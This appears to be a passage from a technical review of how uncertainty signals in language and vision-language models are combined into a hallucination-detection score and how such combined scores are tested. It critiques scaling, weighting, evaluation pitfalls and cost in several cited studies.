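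There is partial evidence on how some pairs of signals overlap. When an answer is a single token, token entropy and sample disagreement measure the same distribution, so they should correlate closely and add little to each other. They should correlate less as answers get longer, because wording affects token entropy much more than it affects meaning. Hedging and sample agreement were only weakly related in the best results that Yona and colleagues plotted. Chen and colleagues found little overlap between the science questions that semantic entropy and P(true) each rated most uncertain, but they didn't report whether the shared questions were the ones the model got wrong.

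Abstention probably catches some errors that token entropy and P(true) miss. A score that uses either token entropy or P(true), depending on answer length, had a mean AUROC of 0.74, and adding abstention raised it to 0.79. There is no comparable evidence for attention dispersion or hedging.

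## How are the signals combined into one score?

The simplest way to merge several signals is to add them with weights. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, do this with all four:

$$u = 0.30\,u_{\text{token}} + 0.25\,u_{\text{attn}} + 0.25\,u_{\text{sem}} + 0.20\,u_{\text{claim}}$$

The first term is the mean token entropy of the response. The other three are

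$$u_{\text{attn}} = -\sum_{j} \bar A_j \log \bar A_j \qquad u_{\text{sem}} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{sim}(r_0, r_i) \qquad u_{\text{claim}} = \frac{\text{hedge words}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

where $\bar A_j$ is the average attention from a claim's tokens to visual token $j$, $r_0$ is the original response and $r_1$ to $r_k$ are further samples. A sentence encoder measures the similarity between responses.

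If a claim scores above 0.3, the system finds the areas of the image that received less than a fifth of the highest attention. It crops and magnifies each area and asks the model a specific question about it, such as whether a fork is visible. The system then revises the answer using fixed rules. It removes or changes a claim that a crop clearly contradicts, and adds hedging words if the crops are ambiguous. It repeats the whole process up to three times.

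Only the attention term describes a single claim. The other three describe the whole response, so if a caption mentions a dog and a frisbee, both objects get the same entropy, consistency and hedging values, and the system can only use attention to decide which of the two to check.

### The units matter more than the weights

Sanogo and Ardiccioni say the weights come from theoretical analysis, but they don't show the derivation, and they recommend testing the weights. They also don't specify how to put the four signals on a common scale, which affects the score much more than the weights do.

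When dispersion is measured in raw nats, attention spread evenly over four visual tokens adds 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35, to the score. That alone is enough to exceed the threshold, even if all four tokens lie on the dog's head. Two hedges in a twenty-token answer add only 0.02.

Suppose a twenty-token answer has a mean token entropy of 0.18, two hedges and an average disagreement of 0.4 with the other samples. Suppose also that its attention to the image is spread evenly over the eight patches that show the dog. Its combined score depends on how one reads the formula.

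| Scaling | Score | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw nats, image attention rescaled to sum to one | 0.69 | Yes |
| Raw nats, no rescaling, a tenth of all attention on the image | 0.28 | No |
| Dispersion divided by its maximum for 256 patches | 0.27 | No |
| The same, with token entropy also divided by its maximum for 150,000 tokens | 0.22 | No |

The first reading would flag almost every claim. Under the second, dispersion could hardly ever trigger a check by itself, because if a tenth of the attention were on the image, that tenth would have to spread over more than 16,000 patches.

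A signal's influence on the ranking depends on its weight times how much it varies. In the first reading, spreading attention from eight patches to all 256 raises the score by 0.87, while going from no hedges to two raises it by 0.02. Dispersion therefore has about forty times the influence of hedging, although its weight is only a quarter larger. Common remedies are to divide each signal by its standard deviation on a reference set, or to convert it into an estimated probability of error using questions with known answers.

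Sanogo and Ardiccioni probably rescaled their signals, since the individual values they report all lie between 0 and 1. If every signal has a maximum of 1, none can raise the score above 0.3 alone, because token entropy contributes at most 0.30 and each of the others at most 0.25. They say they combine the signals because each one detects a different kind of failure, but a claim that only attention dispersion flags would never be checked again.

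### Two examples that don't fit the formula

In one of Sanogo and Ardiccioni's examples, the model says of a car in shadow, "The car is black". Token entropy is 0.41 and disagreement between samples is 0.54, which together contribute 0.26 to the score. Sanogo and Ardiccioni list the absence of hedging words among the reasons the answer crossed the threshold, but in their formula an answer without hedges gets zero for the hedging term, and hedging would have raised the score. The corrected answer says the car "appears" dark and is "possibly" black, so its hedging term is higher than the original's.

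The reasoning in the example is sensible, because an unhedged statement is more worrying when the samples disagree. But a sum with fixed positive weights can't express this interaction between the two signals, whereas a term such as $u_{\text{sem}}(1-u_{\text{claim}})$ could.

The other example is a question about whether there is a fork on a table. There is none, but the model initially gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85. Magnified crops lower this to 0.42 and then to 0.12. The entropies of a yes/no choice with these probabilities are 0.42, 0.68 and 0.37 nats. Token entropy therefore rises sharply before the model reaches the right answer, and ends only slightly below where it started.

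### What the experiments tested

Sanogo and Ardiccioni report results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their main test is POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its adversarial version has 3,000 questions and uses absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown.

| System | Accuracy on POPE-Adversarial |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75.9% |
| Random re-examination instead of uncertainty guidance | 77.2% |
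| No magnified crops | 78.1% |
| No semantic consistency | 79.4% |
| Full system | 80.6% |

Semantic consistency is the only signal Sanogo and Ardiccioni removed on its own, and performance fell by 1.2 points, or 36 questions. The results don't show whether token entropy, attention or hedging helps. Random re-examination also beat the model alone, although they conclude that correction without guidance is ineffective.

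The paper also doesn't measure how well the combined score detects errors. It gives no AUROC for the score or for any of its parts, so its claim that the combination detects hallucinations better than a single signal is untested. Accuracy can improve for reasons other than better detection. The share of "yes" answers fell from 68.2 to 56.4 per cent, and any change that makes a model say "no" more often will improve its accuracy on questions about absent objects if it was answering "yes" too often.

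The score may have flagged most answers. Its initial mean was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 89 per cent of answers started above the threshold. Since 75.9 per cent were right before any correction, at least about 65 per cent of all answers would have been both right and flagged.

The accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers reported for the unmodified model are inconsistent. F1, which combines precision and recall for "yes" answers, equals $2t/(2t+e)$, where $t$ is the share of questions with a correct "yes" and $e$ is the share answered wrongly. The accuracy of 75.9 per cent makes $e$ 24.1 per cent, and the F1 of 77.5 per cent then makes $t$ 41.5 per cent. But if the model said "yes" to 68.2 per cent of the questions, wrong "yes" answers would have to be 26.7 per cent of the total, which is more than the 24.1 per cent it got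 wrong overall.

On the second test, MMHAL-Bench, which has 96 open-ended questions, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 38.5 to 28.7 per cent. The first figure is 37 answers out of 96. No whole number of answers out of 96 gives 28.7 per cent, but an average over several runs could.

Sanogo and Ardiccioni submitted the paper on 8 December 2025 with a reproducibility statement that refers to "proposed experiments" and "expected performance characteristics". The statement lists the contents of their online repository: specifications, proposed test protocols, guidelines and recommended settings. It doesn't list code or experimental data, although Sanogo and Ardiccioni promise both in the conclusion. The statement reads more like a plan than a description of a finished experiment. This and the inconsistent figures are reasons to treat the results as unconfirmed until someone else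 reproduces them.

### Multiplying two signals

Multiplication avoids the problem of units. Measuring entropy in bits instead of nats multiplies every score by 1.44, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a token-based uncertainty $u(y^*)$ for the displayed answer by $U_D(y^*)$, that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared this score with answer probability.

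In the dog example, "beagle" had a negative log-probability of 0.41 and a dissimilarity of 0.4, which multiply to 0.16. "Foxhound" had values of 2.41 and 0.9, which multiply to 2.17.

The second factor has a basis in decision theory. Minimum Bayes risk methods rate an answer by its expected loss. The truth is unknown, so the model's own distribution is used in its place here. If the loss is $1-s(y^*,y)$, where $s$ is the similarity between two answers, the average dissimilarity to the samples estimates the expected loss. Hobelsberger and colleagues describe the whole of CoCoA in these terms, but Vashurin and colleagues call the multiplication heuristic in an early version of their paper. Defining the loss as $u(y^*)\,(1-s(y^*,y))$ does give the product, since $u(y^*)$ doesn't depend on $y$ and comes outside the average. But this choice of loss already assumes that the factors should be multiplied,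 so the case for multiplying still has to come from experiments.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on three open models without instruction tuning, using four question sets, two translation sets and one set of summaries. These are the mean rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B when it wrote its most probable token at each step:

| | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
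| Answer probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Answer probability × dissimilarity | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| Perplexity | 0.381 | 0.386 | 0.369 |
| Perplexity × dissimilarity | 0.454 | 0.481 | 0.387 |

Multiplying by dissimilarity also improved every token-based score in the other two models. But the choice of token-based score can matter more. When the displayed answer was the most probable of several samples, perplexity alone beat the product of answer probability and dissimilarity on questions in all three models (0.532 against 0.484 for Llama).

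Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two factors, which did worse than multiplying them. They argue that a sum underemphasises the interaction between confidence and consistency. A simpler explanation is that the two factors have different scales. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, while the negative log-probability of a long answer can reach dozens of nats, so the sum depends almost entirely on answer probability. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a product beats a properly scaled sum.

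Multiplying the signals also means that a single zero makes the whole score zero, which doesn't happen with a sum. If all the samples agree with the displayed answer, the dissimilarity is zero and so is the score, however high the token entropy is. This is a problem on multiple-choice questions, where token entropy is most useful because samples so often agree. Hedge counts would be an even worse factor, since most answers contain no hedges and would score zero.

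CoCoA improved little on answer probability in the outside test by Hobelsberger and colleagues, which used Llama 3.2 3B. Its AUROC was 0.687 against 0.673 on 500 yes/no questions, and 0.844 against 0.836 on 310 questions about a supplied passage. Differences this small could be chance. The two methods scored the same on TriviaQA, and CoCoA scored 0.05 lower on grade-school mathematics. A likely cause is its general similarity model, which may rate two solutions as nearly identical when they differ only in the final number. Vashurin and colleagues themselves warn that generic similarity measures can miss such errors.

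### Token entropy and a doubt signal inside the model

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) multiplies mean token entropy by a measure of doubt taken from the model's hidden states. The doubt measure resembles hedging, but the model doesn't need to write any hedges.

The method doesn't need answers marked right or wrong. It starts with lists of words that express doubt or certainty, with separate lists for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It uses a linear approximation of the model's later layers to find the direction in the hidden states that makes each word more likely. In each category, it subtracts the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get a single direction. When the model finishes reasoning, the method measures how closely the model's hidden state aligns with each of the four directions, then combines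 the results so that doubt in one category can't cancel certainty in another.

With four categories, the formula keeps the doubt signal between about 0.6 and 2.6. The signal can therefore change the relative scores of two answers by a factor of about four, but unlike CoCoA's dissimilarity, it can never reduce the entropy's contribution to zero.

Braun and colleagues tested the product on mathematics, factual questions and two sets of academic questions. The figures below compare answers of similar length, because wrong answers tend to be longer.

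| AUROC | Token entropy | Doubt signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

The product of the entropy and doubt signals beat each signal alone in every model, and also beat semantic entropy from ten samples. Combining the signals added two points where they were about equally good. In Magistral, where the doubt signal was much stronger, entropy added less than one point. This is better evidence for combining signals than Sanogo and Ardiccioni's, because it compares the combination with each signal on the same answers.

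A correlation with error wouldn't by itself show that the four directions represent doubt. Braun and colleagues pushed the model's hidden states along each direction separately, and in their examples its wording became less certain even on simple questions. This supports their interpretation, although adding noise along arbitrary directions might also make the model hesitate. The result doesn't affect how well the score detects errors.

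### Learning the combination from marked answers

Instead of choosing weights, one can learn them from answers already marked right or wrong. Logistic regression is the standard simple method:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} = b_0 + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + \dots$$

Each $z$ is a signal standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts all the signals on the same scale. The coefficients, learned in training, set each signal's weight and direction. If hedged answers are right more often than unhedged ones, the coefficient for hedging becomes negative.

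More complex classifiers can also learn patterns across an answer. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small neural network three numbers for every token: its entropy and two measures of how much its hidden state varies from layer to layer, one for overall spread and one for direction. These measures are unrelated to attention dispersion. The network processes the tokens in order, so it can respond to a sudden spike. In the false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal, the spread jumps at "Portugal", a change that an average over the sentence would hide.

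| Mean AUROC over seven datasets | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.791 |

The classifier was trained on marked answers, which the other two methods don't use. Even so, on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, its AUROC with the smaller model was only 0.509. The main difficulty for trained scores is handling kinds of questions absent from the training data, because a learned coefficient reflects how a signal relates to error in that data, and the relationship may differ elsewhere. Srey and colleagues report that their features help the classifier on such questions.

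### When less attention to the image is harmless

Raghu and Pandev (2026) had this difficulty in *Don't Blink* when they combined token entropy with attention. They tested three vision-language models that reason before answering: Qwen3-VL-Thinking with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Each answered 300 questions from MathVista (mathematics with diagrams), HallusionBench (misleading pictures) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level science and engineering). Annotators drew boxes around the parts of each image needed for the answer.

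Attention to those parts fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 57 to 91 per cent between the first token of reasoning and the last token of the answer. Raghu and Pandev call this evidence collapse and argue that it is specific to the evidence, but the loss looks more general in their figures. In both Qwen models, attention to the whole image fell by at least as much as attention to the boxes, so the boxes' share of the image attention held steady or grew. Some loss is also to be expected, because each new token of reasoning takes a share of the same total attention.

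Unless the attention weights are rescaled, a drop in attention to the image would make answers look more certain in Sanogo and Ardiccioni's score. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen model's attention to the image fell from about 0.10 to 0.01. If that attention were spread evenly over 256 patches, the drop would cut the attention term's contribution to the score from 0.20 to 0.03.

Token entropy averaged over the full response was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations. Entropy over the final answer alone was much less reliable, and for GLM on HallusionBench it was clearly lower for wrong answers. Raghu and Pandev therefore used full-response entropy as their baseline and asked whether attention could improve it.

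A logistic regression trained on one dataset was tested on another, giving six train-test pairs for each of three models. Adding two measures of attention to the image, one at the end of the answer and one accumulated over the reasoning, improved AUROC in only four of the eighteen pairs. On average, it lowered AUROC by 0.06 for GLM and by about 0.01 for each Qwen model. The largest drop, from 0.732 to 0.588, was for GLM trained on HallusionBench and tested on MathVista.

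Their explanation is that attention means different things in different tasks. To compare two maps, a model has to keep consulting the image. To solve an equation shown in a diagram, it can read the numbers once and then calculate. Raghu and Pandev test this with a regression that includes the product of entropy and attention:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_V V + \beta_{EV} E V + \beta_L L$$

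Here $E$ is the standardised entropy, $V$ is the attention to the image accumulated over the reasoning, and $L$ is the length of the response. When entropy and attention are both below average, $EV$ is positive, so a negative $\beta_{EV}$ means that confident answers with little attention to the image are riskier than the separate effects of entropy and attention would suggest.

On MMMU-Pro, $\beta_{EV}$ was −0.41 for GLM and −0.61 for the larger Qwen model. For an answer one standard deviation below average on both signals, these values multiply the odds of being right by 0.66 and 0.54. On MathVista the coefficient was close to zero or slightly positive. Raghu and Pandev describe the difference between the benchmarks as a change of sign, but GLM's positive value of 0.10 was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a benefit on MathVista is weaker than the evidence for a penalty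 on MMMU-Pro.

### A veto based on attention

If attention matters only for some answers, using it to reject a few of them might work better than adding it to the other signals. In Raghu and Pandev's version, the system first accepts the 90 per cent of answers with the lowest entropy. It then rejects the 5 per cent of these with the least accumulated attention to the image, and raises the entropy limit until it again answers 90 per cent of the questions.

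The veto lowered the error rate in 6 of the 18 pairs and raised it in 12. Its best result was for GLM on MMMU-Pro, where the error rate among accepted answers fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 5 answers out of 258. For GLM on MathVista, the error rate rose by 1.9 percentage points.

Raghu and Pandev say that the sign of $\beta_{EV}$ perfectly predicts whether the veto helps. However, they fitted $\beta_{EV}$ on the same test sets, using the correct answers, so the sign would not be available in advance for a new task. Their results also contradict the claim. Entropy ranks a test set's answers in the same order whichever dataset they train on, and the veto requires no training, so each test result counts for two training-test pairs. They list three successes: GLM and the smaller Qwen model on MMMU-Pro, and GLM on HallusionBench. These account for all six pairs where the veto helped,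 so the larger Qwen model on MMMU-Pro must be among the failures, although its penalty was the largest they reported.

A system that uses this veto would also have to identify which questions require continued attention to the image. Raghu and Pandev assume the task type is known and leave automatic identification to future work.

### Choosing a signal by answer length

When one signal indicates a high probability of error and another a low one, whether the high one should outweigh the low one depends on why they differ. Suppose two signals, both converted to probabilities of error, are 0.5 and 0.5 for one answer and 0.9 and 0.1 for another.

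| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The average gives the two answers the same risk, the product ranks the first as riskier, and the maximum ranks the second as riskier. Averaging reduces noise if both signals are noisy measurements of the same doubt. If each signal detects errors that the other misses, the maximum makes more sense, because a low value from one signal is weak evidence against errors it can't detect. Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest the maximum for high-risk uses, where holding back too many answers is better than letting errors through, but their main results don't include a test of it.

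Another option is to use only the signal that suits the answer. Seifi and colleagues found that token entropy works best on short answers and P(true) on sentences, so their router chooses between them by answer length. For answers of up to five words, it uses the highest token entropy from an extra answer sampled at a temperature of 1. For longer answers it uses P(true), even above 60 words, where semantic methods needed several times as much computation and changed AUROC by at most 0.01.

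Token entropy and P(true) have different units, so the router has to make scores for short and long answers comparable. Seifi and colleagues convert both signals into probabilities of error using binned, graded answers, with a separate conversion for each range of answer lengths.

The system then asks the model the question once more with the abstention prompt. If the model replies "unknown", the system flags the original answer as uncertain, regardless of its score.

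| | Model runs | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, sentences | AUROC, long answers | AUROC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Router | 2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Router with override | 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The router alone therefore matches the best single method with less than a fifth as many model runs. The override produces the whole gain in average AUROC, although abstention alone scored only 0.60. The gain is smallest for long answers, where models rarely abstain.

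Abstention also works better as a veto than attention to the image did. An "unknown" reply indicates doubt about the particular question, while low attention to the image may only mean that the model has already extracted the information it needs.

The result probably overstates the router's performance somewhat, because Seifi and colleagues chose the signal for each length after comparing the signals on the same benchmarks. The router also needs token probabilities, so it can't run on models that return only text. The override hardly changed how many questions a system could answer within an error limit of 20 per cent. Average coverage at that limit was 48 per cent both with and without it, compared with 46 per cent for kernel language entropy. Most of the errors it exposed were probably in answers the system would already have withheld at that limit, while the most confident errors remained.

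## How is a combined score tested, and what can make it look better than it is?

A combined score should predict errors on new questions better than its best single signal does, and by enough to justify its cost. A test that can show this has seven steps:

1. Decide what counts as an error, and who or what will judge it, before computing any scores.
2. Split the questions into a fitting set and a test set. Keep everything that comes from one question, such as its samples and claims, on the same side.
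3. Use only the fitting set to rescale the signals, choose their weights and set any threshold.
4. On the test set, compare the combined score with each of its signals and with free baselines such as answer length.
5. Remove the signals one at a time, refit the rest and measure how much worse the score gets.
6. Repeat the comparison on datasets and models that had no part in the fitting.
7. Report the cost per question, and confidence intervals for the differences between scores.

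Sanogo and Ardiccioni skipped the comparison with single signals and most of the removals, while Raghu and Pandev did test on new datasets.

Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression for rescaling. It fits a curve from uncertainty to expected quality that never changes direction, so it preserves the ranking, whereas sorting answers into bins may not.

Removing one signal at a time can mislead if two signals carry the same information. Removing either one changes little because the other still provides that information, so both look useless. Also removing the two together can reveal this.

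### A redundant signal that seems to help

Suppose a model names dog breeds in one word, and a researcher measures its uncertainty in two ways. Token doubt is one minus the probability the model assigns to its answer. Disagreement is the share of five samples, drawn at temperature 1, that name a different breed. Disagreement is therefore a noisy estimate of token doubt and adds no information to it.

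| Answer | Fitting set: token doubt | Disagreement | Sum | Test set: token doubt | Disagreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

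Token doubt alone puts eight of the nine pairs in the right order in both sets, for an AUROC of 0.89. In the fitting set, the sampling noise happens to correct the ninth pair, so the sum has an AUROC of 1. In the test set, the noise reverses a correct pair, so the sum's AUROC is only 0.78.

Fitting the weights instead of setting them equal would not fix this. Any weight on disagreement more than half as large as the weight on token doubt gives the same two results, so a program that searched the fitting set for the best weights would choose one of these. With a few dozen answers and several signals, a useless signal has many chances to look useful. Chance effects would average out over thousands of fitting answers, and a regression would then give disagreement a weight close to zero.

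### Why better answers do not prove better detection

Some researchers judge a score by whether accuracy rises after the system re-examines the answers it flags, but accuracy can rise even if the score is random. Suppose a model gets 76 of 100 questions right, and the system flags 50 answers at random. On average, 38 of these are right and 12 are wrong. If re-examination corrects half of the wrong answers and makes two of the right ones wrong, accuracy rises to 80 per cent.

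The reverse can happen too. A score might find every error, but if the second look repeats the same mistakes, accuracy won't change.

To measure detection separately from correction, the score's AUROC has to be computed on the original answers, before any correction. It also helps to compare the system with one that re-examines the same number of randomly chosen answers, because any gain that both systems show is not due to the score.

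### When the correctness labels are wrong

AUROC also depends on which answers are labelled correct, and for free text, software usually assigns these labels. A common grader, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Its F1 version penalises extra words. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.29, because one of its six words matches. Many studies count anything below 0.5 as wrong, so they would label the full sentence wrong even though it is correct.

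Random grading mistakes do limited harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a grader flips each label with probability $p$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With one label in ten flipped, an AUROC of 0.84 falls to 0.77. That figure is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. A more general derivation in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) implies a larger drop when they are not. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, half of the answers marked wrong are really right, and 0.84 falls to 0.67. The noise moves every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the methods stay in the same order, apart from chance variation.

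The order can change if the grader's mistakes are related to the score. Suppose 40 of 50 short answers and 40 of 50 long answers are right. Length then has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks 10 of the right long answers wrong because of their extra words, the AUROC of length rises to 0.62. Any uncertainty score that grows with length is inflated in a similar way, including one based on the probability of the whole answer.

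Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect with seven graders, eight uncertainty methods, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question sets. Changing the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length did about as well as real uncertainty methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when another language model judged the answers.

They also had people grade 450 answers, with four people grading each one. Language-model judges agreed best with the human grades. The agreement of ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between question sets. The annotators had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so this check can't detect mistakes in the references.

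Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the grader. They counted how often each method ranked among the top three, first with the average of several language-model judges and then with whichever grader favoured that method most.

| Share of comparisons in the top three | Averaged judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
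| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| P(true) | 25% | 38% |

Answer length reached the top three in almost a third of the comparisons even with averaged judges, ahead of perplexity and semantic entropy, but it came last in the study by Santilli and colleagues. The likely reason is that length is sometimes informative, since wrong answers are often longer. A correlation with length therefore doesn't prove that a score is biased, but there is very little evidence that a score is useful if it can't beat length.

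According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, a method's AUROC can vary with the choice of a single language-model judge, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. That gives a margin of up to about 0.08 either way, which is larger than many of the gains that papers report. They recommend computing AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduces it little further.

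Averaging across judges won't remove a bias they all share. Santilli and colleagues suggest that a judge might react to vocabulary or style, which would matter for scores based on verbal confidence. If judges tended to mark hedged answers wrong, including hedging in a combined score would seem to help more than it does. Tasks that software can check exactly, such as writing programs that must pass unit tests or texts that must meet stated constraints, avoid this problem.

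### A strong result that question difficulty could explain

Even with correct labels, a score may only reflect how hard the questions are. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found this when they tested semantic entropy as a signal for which questions a small model should answer and which it should pass to a large one.

The main test used 250 GSM8K problems and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The small model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the test compared only the final results. It measured each signal against three targets: whether passing the question to the large model would turn a wrong answer into a right one, whether the small model was wrong, and whether the large model was wrong.

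| AUROC on GSM8K | Passing on helps | Small model wrong | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.734 | 0.871 | 0.639 |
| Token log-probability | 0.648 | 0.647 | 0.490 |
| Both combined | 0.749 | 0.852 | 0.608 |
| Difficulty | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.633 |

The small model got 37.2 per cent of the problems right. Both models failed on 42.8 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent where passing the question to the large model helps. A signal that detected every error of the small model but had no information about the large one couldn't separate these last two groups, so its AUROC for "passing on helps" would be only 0.73. Semantic entropy's 0.734 is therefore a good result for a signal taken from the small model alone, although it looks much weaker than 0.871. A paper that reports one of these figures without naming the target could make the signal look better or worse than it is.

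Before GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues got almost as strong a result on 96 synthetic arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. They also tested a rule that needs no model and multiplies the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which software can read from the question. Its AUROCs were 0.839 and 0.830, so drawing ten samples and comparing them had no clear advantage over the rule on these problems.

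GSM8K has no such visible measure, so they used the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. Semantic entropy beat this count by 0.222 at detecting the small model's errors. On a separate sample of 150 problems, the gap was 0.242 (0.863 against 0.621).

They also tried a more flexible control, which scores each problem by the outcomes of others of similar difficulty. Passing a question on helps most at middling difficulty, because both models succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones. A rule that ranks the hardest problems first will therefore predict this benefit poorly, even if difficulty matters a great deal. On GSM8K, the flexible control did no better, scoring 0.499 for "passing on helps" and 0.558 for the small model's errors.

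Pishehvar and colleagues go too far when they treat difficulty on GSM8K as an upper bound on the grounds that it uses the solution. They measure difficulty by the number of calculation lines, which is crude, and a better measure might close part of the gap. Another result does support their conclusion. They predicted the outcome of each new problem from the most similar problems in a lookup table of 150 they had already run. This method uses only the question's text, and its AUROC for the small model's errors was 0.607, far below that of semantic entropy.

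The lookup table also scored misleadingly well on synthetic problems, where it predicted whether the large model would be right with an AUROC of 0.908. Pishehvar and colleagues then found that a problem's neighbours in the table revealed its difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They concluded that the table was only looking up difficulty and predicted that it would fail on GSM8K, where a question's wording reveals less about difficulty. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.23 and the AUROC fell to 0.518.

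### How much room a benchmark leaves

An ideal router, which is right whenever either model is right, can beat always using the large model only on questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. These made up 8.8 per cent of the GSM8K problems but only 2.1 per cent (two of 96) of the synthetic ones, so no signal could have produced a convincing gain on those. A large difference in accuracy between the models doesn't guarantee that such questions exist, since the large model may be right wherever the small one is.

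In a preliminary sample from PopQA, the large model correctly answered none of the questions that the small model got wrong, so passing questions on couldn't help. Both models failed on 72 per cent of the questions because they lacked the facts. Faulty grading had made the results look even worse. The software searched only the last sentence of each reply for the answer, which often came earlier. Grading the whole reply raised the large model's accuracy from 12 to 28 per cent.

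On GSM8K, semantic entropy achieved some of the possible improvement in accuracy. The small model alone scored 37.2 per cent and the large model alone scored 48.4 per cent. When the system passed the 56 per cent of problems with the highest entropy to the large model, accuracy was 52.8 per cent. Passing on a random 56 per cent gave 43.5 per cent, so 6.3 of the 15.6 percentage points gained over the small model did not require an uncertainty signal.

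### Small samples and repeated choices

In a pilot with 15 problems, token log-probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.857, and combining it with semantic entropy raised the AUROC to 1. With 96 problems, token log-probability scored below chance in two runs, at 0.431 and 0.433. The combined score fell to 0.752 and 0.759, well below semantic entropy alone.

On GSM8K, the combination scored 0.015 higher than semantic entropy for "passing on helps" and slightly lower for the small model's errors. The gain is small but may be real, because the combination also led on "passing on helps" in three further runs. The benefit of adding a signal therefore depended on both the dataset and the target.

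The two synthetic runs used the same problems and models, but semantic entropy's AUROC differed by 0.037 only because the small model's samples were new. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore treat differences below 0.04 as noise. That threshold may be too low for some targets, since a repeat on the same 250 GSM8K problems gave 0.682 for "passing on helps" instead of 0.734.

Most papers compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws the test questions at random, with repeats, thousands of times and recalculates the AUROC each time. The interval reflects variation in which questions were chosen, but not variation in the model's samples or the judge's verdicts unless the researcher repeats the sampling and judging too. To compare two scores, researchers should compute both on each redrawn set and take the difference, because hard questions tend to affect both.

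A combined score can also look better than it is when researchers use the test problems to choose between versions of it. Pishehvar and colleagues report improving a router step by step, mainly by adding a classifier trained on the small model's hidden states. AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.895 on 26 held-out problems. But they list each step as kept or discarded beside its score on those same problems. If those scores guided the choices, the 26 problems were no longer an independent test. Accuracy also rose from 57.7 to 61.5 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 26.

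### Counting the cost

Sampling also has to pay for itself. Let a large-model answer cost $\gamma$ times as much as a small-model answer. A system that draws $k$ samples for every question and passes on a share $r$ of them costs $k + r\gamma$ per question, while always using the large model costs $\gamma$. The system is cheaper only if

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

Taking ten samples from the small model and passing 10 per cent of questions to the large one saves compute only if the large model uses more than 11.1 times as much per answer as the small one. The ratio must exceed 14.3 if 30 per cent of questions are passed on, and about 23 at the 56 per cent that worked best on GSM8K. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate from parameter counts that the ratio for their two models is 12. If one small-model answer is one unit of compute, their system therefore used 16.7 units per question, 39 per cent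 more than using the large model every time. They at first counted all ten samples as one unit, which hid the extra compute.

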